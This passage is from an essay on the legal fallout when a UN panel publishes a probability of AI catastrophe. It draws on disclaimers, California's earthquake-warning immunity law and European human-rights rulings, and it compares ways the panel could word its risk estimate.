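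No member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". A member challenged about one sentence could truthfully say that she had doubts about it. Such a disclaimer works less well for a probability. Forty people can broadly agree that a danger is serious while their estimates run from 0.1 to 30 per cent. If they published "5 per cent" under the same disclaimer, readers could not tell whether it was a median, a compromise or a figure that nobody held.

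The United Nations report also "does not represent the views of the United Nations" or the official position of any government. A government can use this disclaimer to show that it did not agree with a warning, but not to show that it never received one.

Under the clause on companies, mentioning a company or its products does not imply UN endorsement. The clause does not cover criticism, so it would not rebut a developer's complaint about lost sales, like the one the pasta maker Birkel made in Germany.

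The disclaimer does not exclude liability or warn against relying on the report. Just above it, the panel describes its report as reflecting "the best available evidence at the time of publication". A claimant's lawyer would surely quote that phrase, because it is close to "best available science", the standard international judges have used to define states' duties on climate change.

### California's earthquake law

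National agencies and their advisers cannot rely on the UN's immunity for their own work, so a national legislature would have to protect them. California has done this for earthquake and volcano warnings. Section 955.1 of its Government Code lets the governor issue a warning about a prediction "determined to have scientific validity". According to the text on Justia, the state and its employees are not liable for injuries that result from issuing a warning or not issuing one. The protection also covers the fact-gathering and evaluation beforehand. Legislators wanted agencies to act responsibly "without fear of consequent financial liabilities", according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

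Because the law protects officials equally whether they issue a warning or stay silent, they have no legal reason to prefer either. It covers only injury claims, so it would not stop a prosecution or a subpoena. A lawyer could also argue that an official who publicly denies a danger, as Bernardo De Bernardinis did in L'Aquila, has done more than fail to issue a warning.

The word "employees" may leave out the outside scientists governments rely on to judge predictions. In California, an advisory committee called the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council helps with this work. Another section on emergency liability, Public.Law's *Government Code section 8657*, mentions the council by name.

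A legislature that wanted to protect AI assessments would have to adapt the legal model, because a governor could not confirm an estimate such as a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2040 one week and cancel it the next. The law could instead cover estimates and reassurances by the staff and named advisers of a public AI institute, provided they acted in good faith and published their method. The main argument against such a law is that people harmed by an honest but careless estimate would lose their claim.

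### What the Strasbourg court has decided

In 1991 a group of experts appointed by a Turkish court examined a rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. Decomposing waste gives off methane, and the experts reported that the site had nothing in place to prevent an explosion. Poor families lived in houses next to it. The authorities did not deal with the gas, and on 28 April 1993 it exploded. The waste buried several houses and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız.

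Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable steps against a danger to life that they know of or ought to know of. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had breached this duty. Officials knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip, and the 1991 report was central to proving it.

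The experts' report identified the gas, the houses in danger and the missing precaution, but did not give a probability. Several councils had asked a Turkish court to set the report aside, which the Strasbourg judges thought indicated a conflict between authorities or delaying tactics. The judges also found that a system to extract the gas would have been effective without taking an excessive share of the state's resources.

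*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus where mudslides were common. A mudslide damaged the protective dam in 1999. A state institute that monitored mountain hazards urged officials to repair the dam, and later to set up observation posts so that residents would at least get a warning, but officials did neither. In July 2000 mudslides killed at least eight people, including Khalimat Budayeva's husband, and the court again found a breach of Article 2.

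The residents of Tyrnauz lost their separate property claim because the judges could not tell how far a repaired dam would have reduced the damage from such violent mudslides. Russia was still responsible for the deaths, because officials had also failed to provide any warning system. The judges said that states have more freedom in dealing with natural disasters than with dangerous human activities, which would presumably include AI.

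### If a government ignored an AI probability

No court has applied Article 2 to an AI catastrophe, so any claim would have to extend these rulings. Suppose that in 2027 the UN panel estimates a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a disaster killing at least a thousand people by 2040, and names engineered pathogens as the most likely route. A European government does nothing, and in 2033 someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills 2,000 people there.

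The victims' relatives could easily prove that the government had received the warning. Guterres announced in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the panel's first report "goes to every government". Courts have already held that an expert warning can establish what the authorities knew. It is still an open question whether a global probability shows a "real and immediate" risk, and the Strasbourg court has never set a numerical threshold.

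The European Court of Human Rights does not require claimants to show that officials knew who would die. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), over toxic waste dumping near Naples, the danger extended across a known area with about 2.9 million residents. Applying the duty to protect life to an entire country would be a further step. The lack of identified victims is a stronger objection before a disaster than after one, when relatives can name the people who died. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), four women could not sue over climate change as individuals because they had not shown that they were exposed to its effects intensely enough, although their association could.

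In the Italian case, the court held that uncertainty about the precise health effects of the waste did not remove the state's duty to act. The court has not considered a danger that some experts call implausible and others existential. A government defending its failure to act could cite the Tokyo High Court, which thought Japan's earthquake forecast too weak to compel TEPCO to build defences quickly. Its defence would be much stronger if it had commissioned its own assessment and honestly concluded that the risk was 0.1 per cent than if it had never assessed the risk.

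States have wide discretion over policy, and the court has repeatedly said that it will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. Gas extraction and observation posts were cheap, specific measures, but a probability does not specify any measure. The relatives would need to find a precaution elsewhere in the panel's report or from other experts, such as requiring laboratories that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. A government that chose those checks over licensing AI models would probably be within its discretion, but one that considered no precautions would find it harder to rely on that defence.

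**Private firms abroad.** Article 2 covers dangerous activities whether the state or a private party carries them out, and private parties dumped much of the waste near Naples. The court has been reluctant to extend a state's duties to people in other countries. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), it refused to let young Portuguese people sue 32 other states over emissions. The United States and China have never joined the European Convention, so the relatives could not use it against those countries, where most frontier developers are based. They could still argue that their own government should have done what it could, such as preparing hospitals or restricting access to an unsafe model.

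Causation might be easier to prove than it was in Japan, where the state avoided liability because the seawall it should have ordered would probably have failed. The Strasbourg court has held that a state can be responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. Applying that test to an AI-designed pathogen is an extrapolation, but checks on DNA orders could plausibly meet it if the attacker had used a laboratory in the country.

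The 5 per cent estimate would probably help the relatives' case less than the panel's description of how the catastrophe could happen. The Turkish and Russian authorities had received warnings about a known danger in a known place, and a remedy was available. A national agency that turned the global figure into an assessment of its own country's laboratories would put its government in a similar position.

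A published probability can also help a government that does act. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific uncertainty, but said that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. If a developer challenged restrictions on its model, the government could use a panel's estimate to show that the restrictions had a scientific basis, though the estimate would not prove that they were proportionate.

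### Five ways to state the danger

How a panel words its estimate affects what each side can do with it later.

| Form | Panel | State | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure ("5 per cent by 2040") | Has to defend one number and the method behind it | Can compare the danger with others, as can a claimant | Faces a figure that lawyers can use to weigh precautions |
| Range ("1 to 10 per cent") | Shows its uncertainty, but critics may quote only one end | May rely on the low end, which a court could treat as a minimum | Can cite the low end while the claimant cites the high end |
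| Attributed spread ("median of 40 experts: 5 per cent") | Makes a statement that stays true whatever happens | Learns how many experts are worried and how much they disagree | Has notice, but can object to the figure as hearsay in the US |
| Verbal terms ("very unlikely") | Risks giving false reassurance | Can dispute what the words required | Can quote the reassuring words |
| No number | Has no estimate to defend, but must explain the omission | Still has notice of any danger the text describes | Faces a case built mainly on its own records |

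Verbal probability terms are risky even on a calibrated scale. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers any probability up to 10 per cent, so a panel that put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent could correctly write that "an AI catastrophe is very unlikely". Most readers would be reassured, and after a disaster the sentence would look like the reassurance in De Bernardinis's interview.

A range gives more information, but only if readers know what it represents. "1 to 10 per cent" could be the panel's uncertainty about one estimate or the lowest and highest answers from its members. In the second case, one member with an extreme view can widen the range, and a government could then dismiss the upper end as one person's opinion.

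A panel could publish the whole distribution of its members' estimates, attributed to them. Suppose ten of forty members put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent, twenty put it between 1 and 10 per cent, and ten put it below 1 per cent. A government could not call the worry a fringe view, although it could point out that the members disagreed. The members would not have to settle on a number that few of them believed, but they would still have to explain why they chose the question and why anyone should trust their answers.

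A single figure is the easiest to follow from year to year. Because the panel reports annually, if its figure rose from 2 to 6 per cent, a claimant could say that any government should have done more from that date. If instead the panel lowered its estimate and a government relaxed its rules shortly before a disaster, the panel would face a complaint of false reassurance, though its members would probably still be immune.

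Any of the numerical forms would be more useful if the panel gave separate estimates for pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control. Separate estimates would make it easier for a state to choose precautions and for a court to judge whether the state had been careless. In a lawsuit involving a developer, the relevant estimate would also correspond more closely to the harm at issue. But the panel would have more numbers to defend, each with less evidence behind it.

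### Publishing nothing

The UN panel has no legal duty to publish a probability. The UN General Assembly asked it for "evidence-based scientific assessments" of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and let the panel's members decide their form. The members would be immune whether or not they included a number. If they left it out, people would still quote other estimates, such as Dario Amodei's 25 per cent.

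States have less freedom to stay silent about what they know. In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), people living near a chemical factory complained that the authorities had not told them about the risks of an accident. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of their right to private and family life, because they lacked the information to judge the danger of staying. The ruling concerned one factory and its neighbours. Requiring a government to tell its whole population the odds of an AI catastrophe would extend the ruling considerably, particularly if publishing the details would help an attacker.

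A government that has made no estimate can say that the science was not ready, though it would have to show that it had tried to find out. That defence fails if its own AI institute has put the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent in an internal paper while ministers tell the public that nobody can quantify the risk. After a disaster, the paper would prove that the government knew of the danger, and the public statement would be evidence that ministers had falsely reassured people.
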